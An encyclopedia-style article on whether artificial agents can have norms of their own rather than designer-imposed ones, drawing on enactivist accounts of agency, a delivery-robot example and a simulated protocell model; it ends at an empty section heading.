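# Intrinsic and designer-imposed norms in artificial agents

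## What it means for a norm to be an agent's own

Philosophers of biology and cognitive scientists use the word "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard by which something a system does counts as a success or a failure, or as better or worse. This use is much wider than the moral one, since a heart that pumps too weakly falls short of a norm but nobody thinks it has done wrong. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts living things with glaciers, which constantly act on their surroundings but have nothing to get right or wrong. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, make the same point with planets, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

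Artificial agents are programs and robots that take in information about their surroundings and act on them. They are subject to norms, since people build them for a purpose and complain when they fall short of it. The disagreement is over whose norms these are. A designer-imposed norm is a standard whose content came from whoever built, trained or instructed the system. An intrinsic norm holds because of what the system is or does, regardless of what any observer or designer wants.

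The worry behind the distinction is an old one in artificial intelligence. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, read several classic criticisms of the field, John Searle's Chinese Room argument among them, as variations on a single problem: how to design a system so that features of the world matter from the system's own perspective, and not only from the designer's. More than vocabulary depends on the answer, because Butlin and Barandiaran's group both make norms part of what it takes to be an agent at all. (A necessary part, for Butlin, and not a sufficient one. The heart has a norm and is no agent.)

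### Four ways for a delivery robot to fail

Suppose a courier company instructs a delivery robot to arrive on time and to keep its battery above 20 per cent. The robot reaches a customer's door twenty minutes late with 14 per cent left, and the customer says that it failed. She could mean any of four largely unrelated things.

The simplest reading is that the robot missed a standard that she holds. Anyone can hold a standard of this sort, and a neighbour who resents robots on the pavement may count a stalled one as a good result. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, and argue that an observer can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.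 They support this with a known result from inverse reinforcement learning, which is the attempt to work out a system's goal from its behaviour. If a goal is a rule that gives outcomes a numerical score, then a rule that scores everything zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no choice worse than another. Behaviour alone therefore never picks out one goal, and the observer needs a further principle, such as Daniel Dennett's proposal to ask how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends, in nearly all cases, on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

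That conclusion seems to go further than the zero-score result supports. The result limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but it leaves open whether facts about the system's internal workings or origins settle the matter. Abel and colleagues would presumably reply that counting those facts is another choice of frame. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an observer who judges a system by the observer's own standards has not yet found a norm that belongs to the system. On their view, a naturalistic account has to find that norm in the nature of the system itself.

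The customer might instead mean that a part of the robot, such as a wheel motor with worn bearings, is not doing what it is for. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argues that judgements like this are more than disappointed expectations. A pen that didn't fall when dropped would be astonishing, but nobody would call it a bad pen, as they would if it released no ink. And a driver who finds that the headlights have been on all night may say that the car ought to start while fully expecting that it won't. The complaint doesn't always amount to blaming the designer either, since an old car that no longer starts is malfunctioning even if its makers did everything they should have. Vaesen concedes that these examples may not be decisive. They do show that malfunction differs from lateness, since a robot in perfect order arrives late when a bridge is closed, and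 one with a failing motor may arrive early if the route runs downhill.

Or she might mean that the robot registered an error and had to correct it. At ten to three, its controller calculates that it is behind the timetable and raises its speed; at 19 per cent charge, the robot turns towards a charger. In both cases, the machine compares a measured value with a stored one and acts to shrink the gap, regardless of the customer's opinion. If the robot's clock runs twenty minutes slow, the robot can reach her door late without registering an error. If the battery gauge sticks at 15 per cent, the robot will go back to charge with a full battery.

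Finally, the afternoon may have left the robot itself worse off. This reading is by far the hardest to make sense of for a machine. A robot with a flat battery sits on the pavement until someone plugs it in, and then it carries on as before. The battery rule can make it seem that the robot is harmed, because running out of power sounds like starving, but the loss falls on the company, which has to send a van. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues more generally that a machine serves the interests of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. In a comparison he borrows from McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner circulates fluid for the good of the air conditioner's performance, which in turn benefits the owner, who is the final beneficiary.

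### The thermostat's set point

A standard does not become a system's own just by being inside the system. The standard counterexample is a thermostat. A resident turns the dial to 20°, and the device senses the room temperature, compares it with the set point, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The thermostat detects and corrects errors by a standard it physically contains, but the resident chose that standard and the device cannot change it.

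*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) compares a thermostat with a flame, a hurricane and a cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms governing their persistence have different origins, and a user or designer assigns the thermostat's function. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which classifies artificial systems by who holds authority over what they do, treats the thermostat's set point as a minimal mandate. The thermostat only compares the current temperature with the set point and does not weigh what the difference means in the situation, so the paper classifies it as a delegated system and does not call it an agent.

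A thermostat's standard is only loosely attached to the device. If someone turns the dial from 20° to 15°, the thermostat corrects towards 15° exactly as well as it did towards 20°, and nothing about the device has gone better or worse. The same is true of the delivery robot if an engineer changes 20 per cent to 5 in a settings file. A standard can be "inside the system" because it is stored there, or because it holds in virtue of what the system is. The set point is inside only in the first sense.

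### Four questions that run together

Arguments about whether a norm is an agent's own tend to mix up four questions. What makes the norm exist? Where did its content come from (for example, why is a threshold set at 20 per cent rather than 30)? Is the agent sensitive to the norm? Is anything at stake for the agent when it falls short?

Knowing whether a system is sensitive to a condition, has something at stake in it, or controls it tells us less about the other two than people tend to assume. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature but has nothing at stake. A system can also have something at stake without being in control. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a kitten whose mother keeps its temperature within the range it needs to stay alive. This meets one of the kitten's norms, but the mother provides the warmth. They also discuss a person with a Parkinson's tremor. Her body produces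 the movement, but no norm of hers governs it, so originating inside an agent is not enough to bring an action under a norm.

Writers differ on how sensitive to a norm a system must be. A heart is subject to a standard whether or not anything in it measures how much blood it pumps. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), an article in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, requires more for behaviour to count as guided by a norm. The system must discriminate better from worse in the present, and that discrimination must play a part in what it does. Behaviour that is favourable only by accident, or only because of past learning or selection, does not qualify. This is a condition on following a norm, so a norm could still apply to something that does not meet it.

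Once these questions are separated, two quick arguments look weaker. The first is that the norm is not the robot's own because an engineer picked the 20 per cent. This treats an answer about the norm's content as an answer about its existence. People get many of their norms from others, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm's origin may lie partly outside the individual who adopts it and succeeds or fails by it. The second argument is that the norm is the robot's own because the robot monitors its battery and acts on the reading. This infers the norm's existence from the robot's sensitivity to it, and by the same reasoning a thermostat's set point would be the thermostat's own norm. Either argument might still work with a further premise, and most of the dispute is about those premises.

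### How designers set standards

Designers can give a system a standard in several ways. The most direct is a specification, a written statement of what the system must do. The robot's specification might require it to head for the nearest charger when its battery falls below 20 per cent. A programmer turns this requirement into code, which then runs every time the robot checks its battery. The specification guides the people who build and test the robot, but it affects the finished machine only through the code they wrote.

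Much of what a modern robot does comes from training instead. A training loss is a number that measures how far a system's output is from the output its designers wanted, and training adjusts the system's internal settings, called weights, to reduce it. When the designers supply the right answer for each example, engineers call this supervised learning. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The network receives an image and gives each category a probability. The training procedure then uses the correct label to adjust the weights so that the right answer becomes more likely. The robot's camera software could learn to tell kerb from road this way.

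A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a learning system does or brings about, and training makes the system score well on it. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, nobody gives the system the right answer. The system acts, observes the resulting state of the world, and receives the number, and training aims for a high total over a whole run. Suppose the designers give a delivery robot 10 points for each punctual delivery and take away 15 whenever its charge falls below 20 per cent, and it has two parcels left to deliver. If it drives straight to the first address, it earns 10 points but loses 15 on the way, then has to charge and misses the second deadline, for a total of minus 5. If it charges first, it delivers the first parcel late for no points and the second on time for 10. Training on these totals favours charging first, although no designer wrote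 that rule down. The result of training is a policy, a disposition to produce particular outputs in particular situations.

The most recent method is used with language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more text. A system prompt is text that an operator places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. If the courier company uses a language model to answer customers' messages, its system prompt might instruct the model to apologise for delays and never to promise a refund. The prompt is part of the model's input and does not change its weights, and the operator can rewrite it before the next conversation.

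The methods act at different times. A loss or reward function shapes a system during training and usually stops operating afterwards, though some systems keep learning in use. A coded rule or system prompt acts while the system runs. One robot may have standards of all these kinds, and they may conflict.

The timing affects what counts as goal-directed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent, roughly, as anything that would adapt its behaviour if it learned that its actions had different consequences. A finished thermostat fails this test because it would go on switching as before if it were fitted to a different heater. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, since they would follow a different policy only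 after retraining in a different environment. The paper concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If the delivery robot is moved to a city with icy pavements, its policy may keep driving it at the old speed. Its reward does not drop, because nobody is computing it any more. An engineer who says that the robot now fails by its reward function is applying a standard that once shaped the robot but no longer affects it.

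### The two main answers

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama compare the two main accounts of where a system's norms come from. One explains them by the system's current organisation and the other by its past.

Enactivists hold that mind and meaning arise from how a self-maintaining system deals with its surroundings. They say that a norm is a system's own when failing to meet it threatens, directly or indirectly, the processes that keep the system going. These processes would run down without one another's support, a condition enactivists call precariousness. The norm comes from the system's viability conditions, the internal and external conditions under which it can continue to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that something other than a living organism could have such norms.

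According to the historical account, norms come from selection or learning. Hearts, for example, are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why selection preserved earlier hearts. Butlin extends this idea to machines and argues that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals, while supervised learning produces systems that perform functions without having goals.

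## How the need to keep existing is said to create norms

Enactivists trace an agent's own norms to what it must do to go on existing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some systems exist only because they continually remake themselves.
2. The processes that do the remaking depend on one another, and each would run down if the others stopped supporting it.
3. Some events therefore help such a system to continue and others harm it, whatever an observer thinks of them.
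4. There is therefore something that the system ought to do, for itself and not for an observer.

The first two steps describe physics and chemistry, and the third follows from them fairly easily. The fourth introduces an "ought", and critics doubt that one follows from the conditions of survival.

*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) uses a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, as its worked example. The protocell runs on a cycle of three reactions. A molecule A turns into B and some waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule, M. C then combines with a molecule of food to make two molecules of A. Each cycle therefore uses one molecule of food and produces a unit of waste, one M and one additional A. The membrane molecules assemble into a wall that surrounds the reactions and controls how fast food gets in.

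These reactions set limits for one another. B has to produce M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay, or the cell disintegrates. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough to keep the cell from bursting, but fast enough to keep the cycle going. A chemist's wishes don't change which rates keep the cell intact, and there is no dial for setting them, as there is on a thermostat. The cell can fail to stay within these limits, because its falling apart is also consistent with the laws of chemistry.

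However, the first three steps also seem to fit a tornado, and few people would conclude that a tornado ought to do anything. Unlike a rock, which keeps its shape until something breaks it, a tornado lasts only while energy flows through it. Its whirling pattern helps to hold it together, and the weather can sustain it or end it.

Barandiaran doesn't count the tornado as an agent either, because it disappears when the temperature or pressure changes and can't do anything to prevent this. It also has no division of labour. His clearest example of this lack is the Bénard cell, a rolling pattern that forms in a liquid heated from below. Every molecule contributes to the pattern in the same way, whereas B and M do different jobs in the protocell. Each reason adds a condition to the four steps, and much of the argument's history consists of attempts to work out which conditions are needed.

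### From Jonas to Di Paolo

The argument starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's question of what makes a thing the same thing over time. In a 1968 essay that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he wrote that people give an artefact its identity. Suppose the courier company replaces its robot's wheels, then its battery and finally its computer. Whether this is still robot number 12 depends on the company's records. An organism also replaces its material, through metabolism, but it does this itself, and the organisation that carries out the replacement persists. Jonas described this kind of identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

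Barandiaran and colleagues find a regress here. The people who give the robot its identity must already have identities, and if those came from other people, the others would need identities too. So some things must have an identity that nobody gave them. The regress doesn't show that robots can't be among those things. Jonas relied on metabolism to show that. A stone continues by inertia, whereas an organism continues only through "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all". He concluded that existing is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. He also thought that organisms with more freedom have more needs, since an animal that can move about and choose its food depends on more things going right than a simpler organism does.

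Many biologists would call this a manner of speaking. On the usual view, natural selection makes organisms look as if they had purposes, and a plain factual description can always replace talk of purpose. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, blame this view on a narrow reading of Immanuel Kant. Kant believed that humans can't understand an organism in purely mechanical terms and have to judge it as a "natural purpose". But he took this to be a fact about human judgement, and he left open what, if anything, lay behind it.

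Weber and Varela thought that biology could now go further than Kant had. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had developed a theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that regenerate the network and mark it off as a unit. A cell is the standard example. Weber and Varela argued that this theory gives Jonas's claim a scientific basis because it is an empirical theory of life. In their view, organisms really are "subjects having purposes according to values encountered in the making of their living".

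They emphasize that Jonas and the autopoiesis school reached similar views independently. The agreement is suggestive, but it probably won't persuade a biologist who accepts every chemical detail of self-production and still asks why it amounts to a purpose.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, raises a different problem, which is that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A system either keeps its organisation or loses it. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that a system could in theory go on producing itself without any means of compensating for trouble, though it would survive only as long as nothing seriously disrupted it. Some bacteria that live inside other organisms come close to this, since their hosts provide such a stable environment that they don't need to move. Self-production alone therefore distinguishes living systems from dead ones,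 but it doesn't determine whether a living system is doing better or worse.

Di Paolo proposed that such a system also needs adaptivity. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, explain this using a system's viability set, which is all the internal and external changes the system can undergo without its organisation breaking down. An adaptive system is sensitive to changes carrying it towards the edge of that set and can act to turn back. It may change internally, for instance by bringing a new compound into its metabolism, or move somewhere better.

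Suppose that two bacteria are in water where the sugar is running out. One drifts until there is too little left to live on. The other registers the fall, swims to where there is more, and stops responding once the level has recovered. At the start both are equally alive, but only the second responds to the falling sugar as a problem. Di Paolo described an action as having just these phases: sensing a negative tendency, activating a response, overturning the tendency and switching the response off. (A thermostat goes through the same phases on a cold evening. What it lacks, on this view, is a tendency that is negative for the thermostat.)

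Flocks of birds lack adaptivity. Simulated flocks need only three rules: avoid collisions, match neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. Stapleton and Froese accept that a flock may form itself as a unit and move itself about. But to adapt, it would have to alter its internal dynamics, which consist only of these three rules, and the flock would end if the birds stopped following them. An ant colony is a better candidate, because its members respond to the state of the whole colony and keep properties such as food supply and temperature within a workable range.

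Enactivists don't entirely agree on what adaptivity contributes. Stapleton and Froese say that it grounds normativity, which suggests that a system without it has no norms. Yet the drifting bacterium seems to get into difficulty as the sugar level falls, even though it does nothing in response. If so, the norm exists without adaptivity, which only makes the system sensitive to it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition fits this second view better.

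### The conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues begin by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions for agency from this description, which they hope nobody will dispute, and argue that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

Individuality requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. Physical attachment isn't enough either. The parts of a clock are connected, but someone with an interest in telling the time has to decide what belongs to it as a clock.

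The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which requires the system to be an active source of its interaction with its environment. This is hard to define. A gliding bird seems to be acting when it steers with very small movements, even though the wind carries it, so defining the agent as whatever supplies the energy seems wrong. Another approach is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in the environment. But diving off a cliff into the sea differs physically from falling off it for only a split second, and a statistical measure would probably miss that difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

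Barandiaran and colleagues settle on something weaker than causation. An agent modulates its coupling with the environment, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions and constraints called Q. This relation is symmetrical and would describe two colliding billiard balls just as well. In the third equation, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, p, during an interval of time, T. This breaks the symmetry, because there is no matching equation in which the environment does the same.

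For the diver, p includes the contact between her feet and the rock. A sequence of muscle movements, which is a change in S, removes that contact and puts her into free fall. Gravity causes the fall, but the fall is still part of her action because she changed the conditions under which gravity acts on her. If somebody had pushed her, the change would have come from outside. If she had made the same movements in a field, she would only have hopped, so what an action amounts to also depends on parts of Q that the agent doesn't control.

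The equations are less decisive than they look because, as Barandiaran and colleagues concede, the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition on the coupling or as another variable within it. If the diver's contact with the rock were modelled as an ordinary variable, the third equation might have nothing left to describe. They reply that some constraints, such as the cliff edge, are hard to treat this way, but they would still like a more principled criterion for the distinction.

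Normativity, the third condition, requires the system to regulate its coupling with the environment to satisfy a norm that arises from its own organisation. Modulating the coupling isn't enough, since a Parkinson's tremor does that without being an action.

### The definition clause by clause

The three conditions say what an agent must be like, but they don't say what kind of system could meet them. For that, Barandiaran and colleagues give a definition in five clauses. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

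- **1.1** S is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which each would tend to run down if something isolated it from the network;
- **1.2** the outside processes that can affect S, and that S affects, make up its environment, E;
- **1.3** S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E;
- **2.1** S modulates the coupling C, altering the constraints on how S and E affect each other;
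- **2.2** this modulation is adaptive, so that it contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up S.

A system that meets the first three clauses is an autonomous system in the enactivist sense. Clause 1.1 is the most important of these because it gives a test of what belongs to the system that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A cell's reactions belong to the cell because they support one another. A process that only supplies the cell with food lies outside it because that process doesn't need the cell. The words about running down describe the system's precariousness. If the component processes could carry on alone, the network wouldn't have to do anything to keep them going.

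Clauses 1.1 and 1.3 introduce the norms. Each way in which a change inside or outside the network could make it lose its organisation gives rise to a specific norm. The second group of clauses provides the asymmetry, since the system adjusts its interactions with the environment in relation to those norms.

The opening phrase, "for a particular coupling", means that a system can be an agent in some of its interactions and not in others. The woman with the tremor, for example, is an agent when she reaches for a cup, even while her hand shakes.

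Clause 2.2 causes a difficulty if taken literally. A bacterium that swims towards a poison because the poison resembles food does nothing to maintain itself, yet it still seems to be acting, though badly. Barandiaran and colleagues say elsewhere that regulation can fail, so they presumably mean that the modulation generally contributes to self-maintenance but need not do so every time.

They apply the three conditions to five cases:

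| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does it generate the norm for the interaction? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
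| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails the condition in the first column because only its container holds it together. The other conditions apply only to individuals, so they don't apply to the gas. Passive osmosis fails for the same reason as the warmed kitten. A cell may benefit when sugar concentrations balance across its membrane, but the cell doesn't cause them to balance.

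Of the five cases in the table, only the bacterium meets all the conditions, and only its behaviour regulates something the system needs. By swimming towards food, it maintains the metabolism that powers its swimming. None of the cases is a machine, so the table does not show how the conditions apply to machines.

### Neither life nor mortal danger

Barandiaran and colleagues reject the claims that only living things can be agents and that only matters of life and death can concern agents, though readers often take both to be part of this theory.

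They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes in clause 1.1 may be chemical reactions, tissues and organs, large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. Several other writers in the same tradition instead restrict autonomy to metabolism or to biological organisation more broadly. A habit, for example, might persist only because a person keeps acting on it, and might support other habits that sustain it. A network of such habits could have its own conditions for continuing, in addition to those of the body.

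The claim that being alive is sufficient to meet the definition is limited to conditions that require living systems to regulate their interactions. A bacterium whose host supplies everything it needs may not qualify, even though it is alive.

Tomczyk also thinks a system can meet the conditions without being alive. She argues that a person together with a cognitive device they use, or an organised group of people, can meet them as a whole. Neither whole is alive, but on her account each meets the conditions only because it has living parts. She suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anyone ever built one, would work just like an organism without being biologically alive.

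Barandiaran keeps the three conditions in his 2025 paper and still thinks people are right to attribute agency to dogs, governments and one another. He now describes agents as complex networks of parts that do different jobs and together sustain the whole, far from thermodynamic equilibrium (the state a system settles into when no energy flows through it). The 2009 definition required the processes to depend on one another but not to do different jobs. The newer wording therefore makes it easier to exclude Bénard cells and leaves room for agents that aren't organisms.

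The 2009 paper says that an agent's identity must be "jeopardized at the proper level", but adds that the threat need not bear directly on the agent's continuation. It may be a tension or imbalance that the whole system is drawn into correcting, which helps it avoid more serious threats later. For example, someone who gets up for a glass of water is rarely close to dying of thirst. Barandiaran and colleagues also suggest that the threat need not be to the body, since the need to maintain habits or coherent behaviour can govern what an agent does as much as biological survival can.

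This makes the theory more plausible for human beings, most of whose norms have little to do with staying alive. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because there are reasonably clear tests for whether a cell has disintegrated but much less clear ones for a network of habits. An enactivist who appeals to such a network needs to show that its parts would run down without one another. Otherwise, almost any regular behaviour could count as self-sustaining.

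### Why a fixed rule falls short

Barandiaran and colleagues argue in a footnote that a designer can't satisfy the theory by installing a regulator, a component that monitors some quantity the system needs and corrects it. A subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the current state and organisation of the rest of the system, acts on that system as an external constraint. This is true even if the subsystem is physically inside the system, because nothing the rest of the system does can influence the norm. Only modulation that arises from the system as a whole can be sensitive to norms that the system as a whole defines.

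The delivery robot's battery rule, which sends it to charge at 20 per cent, is a regulator of this sort. Suppose a new battery carries the robot 20 kilometres on a full charge, so 20 per cent is enough for 4 kilometres. The rule works if the nearest charger is 3 kilometres away. Two years later, a full charge lasts only 10 kilometres and 20 per cent is enough for 2. The robot still leaves for the charger at 20 per cent, so it stops a kilometre short. The norm it applies has stayed the same even though what it needs to keep running has changed. The bacterium in the table is different because its swimming depends on its metabolism, so a change in metabolism can change how it swims.

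The footnote calls this requirement logically necessary, which seems too strong. A fixed rule can serve a system well as long as conditions stay the same, and organisms appear to use some rules of this kind. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves ask, at the end of their paper, what to make of a reflex that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it. They leave this question open, along with the question of how exactly a system can be sensitive to norms that emerge from all its dependencies at once.

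An engineer could answer part of the objection fairly easily by having the robot measure how far it travels on each charge and raise the threshold as the battery ages. The norm would then change with the robot's condition. The robot would still fail the definition for a more basic reason.

### Where the robot fails

The robot does well on clause 2.1. When it turns towards a charger or speeds up, it changes how it and the street affect each other, much as the diver does.

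Clause 1.1 is the one the robot fails, though less obviously than one might expect. Its processes arguably form a loop, since driving takes it to the charger, charging restores the current, and the current makes driving possible. Each process depends on another and would stop without it. If this were enough, a robot that recharges itself would be a small autonomous system, and its battery level would matter to it.

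But the loop leaves out nearly everything that makes up the robot. Driving and charging do not build the motor, mend the wheels or replace the battery when it wears out. When the battery is flat and the loop stops, the robot keeps its organisation because its materials are stable, as a rock's are. In Barandiaran's terms, it is a conservative structure that can channel energy, and it needs people to design it and keep it in existence.

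Failure at clause 1.1 also affects the clauses that refer to S, because without a network that sustains itself there is no S to determine what belongs to the robot. Stapleton and Froese observe that the boundaries of ordinary robots depend on the perspective and interests of an observer. The courier company may or may not count the parcel locker and the navigation server as parts of its robot, and nothing in the machine makes either answer wrong. The conditions in clause 1.3 likewise come from the company, which wants punctual deliveries and a charged battery. The robot also can't meet clause 2.2, because there are no processes of the right kind for its driving to maintain. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude more generally that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising an externally fixed function, is not a model of agency.

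Design seems to matter less than the other kind of human help that Barandiaran mentions. Needing a designer concerns the robot's origin, and the 2009 paper allows that agents may owe a great deal to others for their origin and development. Even needing others to survive can't be decisive, since a kitten would soon die without its mother. The difference is whether the recipient takes part in its own maintenance. The mother supplies warmth and milk, but the kitten's own metabolism turns the milk into tissue, whereas the robot contributes nothing to the repair when a technician fits a new motor.

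## A simulated cell that sets a norm and follows it

Under the 2009 definition, an agent regulates its interactions with its environment according to norms that its own viability conditions establish. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) aimed to define such norms precisely. They simulated a very simple cell, calculated from its chemistry what it needs to survive, and checked whether its movements helped it meet those needs.

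### Two gaps in earlier models

Most earlier models of survival followed the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In his scheme, an animal lives as long as a few essential variables, such as its temperature and water level, stay within certain limits. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions then produce waste faster than the waste can escape. The norm for this cell is to stay below 57°C.

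Under that norm, the cell can never be failing but still able to recover, because it meets the norm at 56°C and is dead at 58°C. Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity helps a little, because it concerns tendencies towards the limit as well as the limit itself. But adaptivity only requires a system to respond when it is "sufficiently close" to the limit, and the definition doesn't specify how close that is.

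The other gap concerns the distinction between norm-establishing and norm-following, which goes back to Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine. Norm-establishing is whatever makes some states good for a system and others bad, and norm-following is behaviour that accords with such a norm. Modellers had usually studied one without the other. Some stipulated survival limits for a simulated animal and studied how it stayed within them. Others let the limits arise from a simulated metabolism but did not model behaviour. Randall Beer, who models adaptive behaviour, admitted that the separation was somewhat artificial but thought it reasonable for anyone willing to take the animal's existence for granted.

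### The metabolism

The simulated metabolism has only two ingredients. A is the concentration of all the chemicals in the cell's self-producing network, and F is the concentration of everything the network feeds on. Two units of A combine with one of F to make three of A. This reaction also runs backwards, and A steadily breaks down into waste. The concentration of A therefore changes at the rate

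dA/dt = kf·F·A²/2 − kb·A³/6 − kd·A

where the terms on the right stand for growth, the backward reaction and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set kf and kd to 1 and kb to 0.45, which gives

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

If F stays at 1.4, growth balances the losses at three values of A: zero, about 1.76 and about 7.57. A cell that starts slightly above 1.76 grows to 7.57 and stays there. A cell that starts slightly below 1.76 shrinks to nothing, because growth depends on the square of A and so falls faster than decay does.

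With less food, the two upper values move towards each other and eventually disappear. Apart from A = 0, the balance points are the solutions of 0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0. This quadratic has a real solution only if (0.5F)² is at least 4 × 0.075 × 1 = 0.3, so F must be at least about 1.1. Below that level, the cell is dying however much A it has.

### Viable, precarious and terminal

These results divide the cell's possible states, each a pair of values for A and F, into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food stays as it is. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless the food increases. In the terminal region, it is still alive but no possible change can save it. This region exists because F can only rise so fast, for example because a membrane limits how quickly food enters. Barandiaran and Egbert don't put a number on that limit, so the terminal region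 has no exact edge in their model.

(The "precarious region" is narrower than precariousness in the usual enactivist sense. A breaks down in every region, so a viable cell is precarious in that sense too. It just makes new A fast enough to keep up.)

The precarious region deals with the all-or-nothing problem, because a cell can fall into it and recover. The cell also needs more food when less of the cell is left. When A is 3, the decline stops if F is about 1.12. F has to be 1.3 when A is 2, and 2.15 when A is 1. Nobody programmed a threshold into the cell, but its requirement changes with its condition, unlike the delivery robot's 20 per cent rule, which stayed the same as the battery aged.

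Barandiaran and Egbert then use a normative field to measure how badly off a precarious cell is. For each state in the precarious region, the field gives the smallest steady rise in F that would bring the cell into the viable region before its decline became irreversible. They draw the field as arrows on a map of the regions. The arrows are short where the cell has plenty of A, since it has time to recover, and long where A and F are both low. The viable region has no arrows because a cell there doesn't need a rise in F.

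Norm-following can now be defined as system behaviour whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, a precarious cell follows its norm if its movement raises F and goes against it if its movement lowers F. Movement that has no effect on F is neutral, though a cell that stays neutral in the precarious region dies.

### Swimming towards food

To give the cell some behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert placed it near a patch of food that is richest at the centre. One version of the cell moves roughly like the bacterium *E. coli*, swimming straight ahead while the food seems to be increasing and otherwise turning to face a random direction. Each reading of the food level contains a small random error, so the cell sometimes registers an increase as a decrease, or the reverse.

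They show three runs of this version, with the cell starting at different distances from the centre. The cell that starts farthest out dies, even though it is swimming the right way by the end. Another survives despite two lapses. It swims away from the centre for a while before it reaches the viable region, and later it strays out and has to return. They call these lapses mistakes, and can do so without mentioning what they wanted the cell to do.

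In the other version, the cell always moves straight towards the centre, with no randomness. At a distance x from the centre, F = 2e^(−x²) and the cell's speed is 0.1x.

### One cell, worked through

A cell of this direct-climbing kind with A = 3, at a point where F = 1, is about 0.83 units from the centre. Growth adds 4.5 to A per unit of time, but the backward reaction removes 2.025 and decay removes 3, so A is falling at a rate of 0.525. The cell is in the precarious region, and since F is below 1.09, it will die if it stays where it is.

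The cell would start to grow if it were moved at once to a place where F was just above 1.12, about 0.76 units from the centre. If F rose gradually instead, A would keep falling in the meantime, so F would have to end up higher. The paper gives no figure for this state, but solving its equations step by step puts the smallest sufficient rise in F at about 0.06 per unit of time, which is the length of the normative field's arrow at that point.

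The cell swims inwards, which initially raises F at a rate of about 0.139. F is changing in the right direction and at more than twice the necessary rate, so the cell is following its norm. After slightly more than one unit of time, F has reached about 1.14 and A has fallen to about 2.74. Growth then exceeds the losses, and the cell recovers.

If the cell swims at a fifth of that speed, F rises by less than 0.03 per unit of time, and the cell dies. It is still following its norm, because it moves in the right direction, even though it fails to meet the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert accept this consequence of their definition. A cell that swam outwards would be acting against the norm, but the norm would be the same, since the boundary of the viable region doesn't depend on whether or how the cell moves.

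The same equations give the fate of cells in other states:

| A | F | Level of F that would stop the decline at once | If the cell stays put | If it climbs at the paper's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | Already above it | Lives | Lives |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.12 | Dies | Lives |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.30 | Dies | Dies |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.15 | Dies | Dies |

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, from which the cell can swim to safety, and a futile region, from which it can't. The cell with A = 2 and F = 1 is in the futile region because it swims too slowly to reach safety in this patch of food before it dies. A faster cell might live. The cell with A = 1 needs more food than the patch has even at its centre, where F is 2.

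### What the modellers chose

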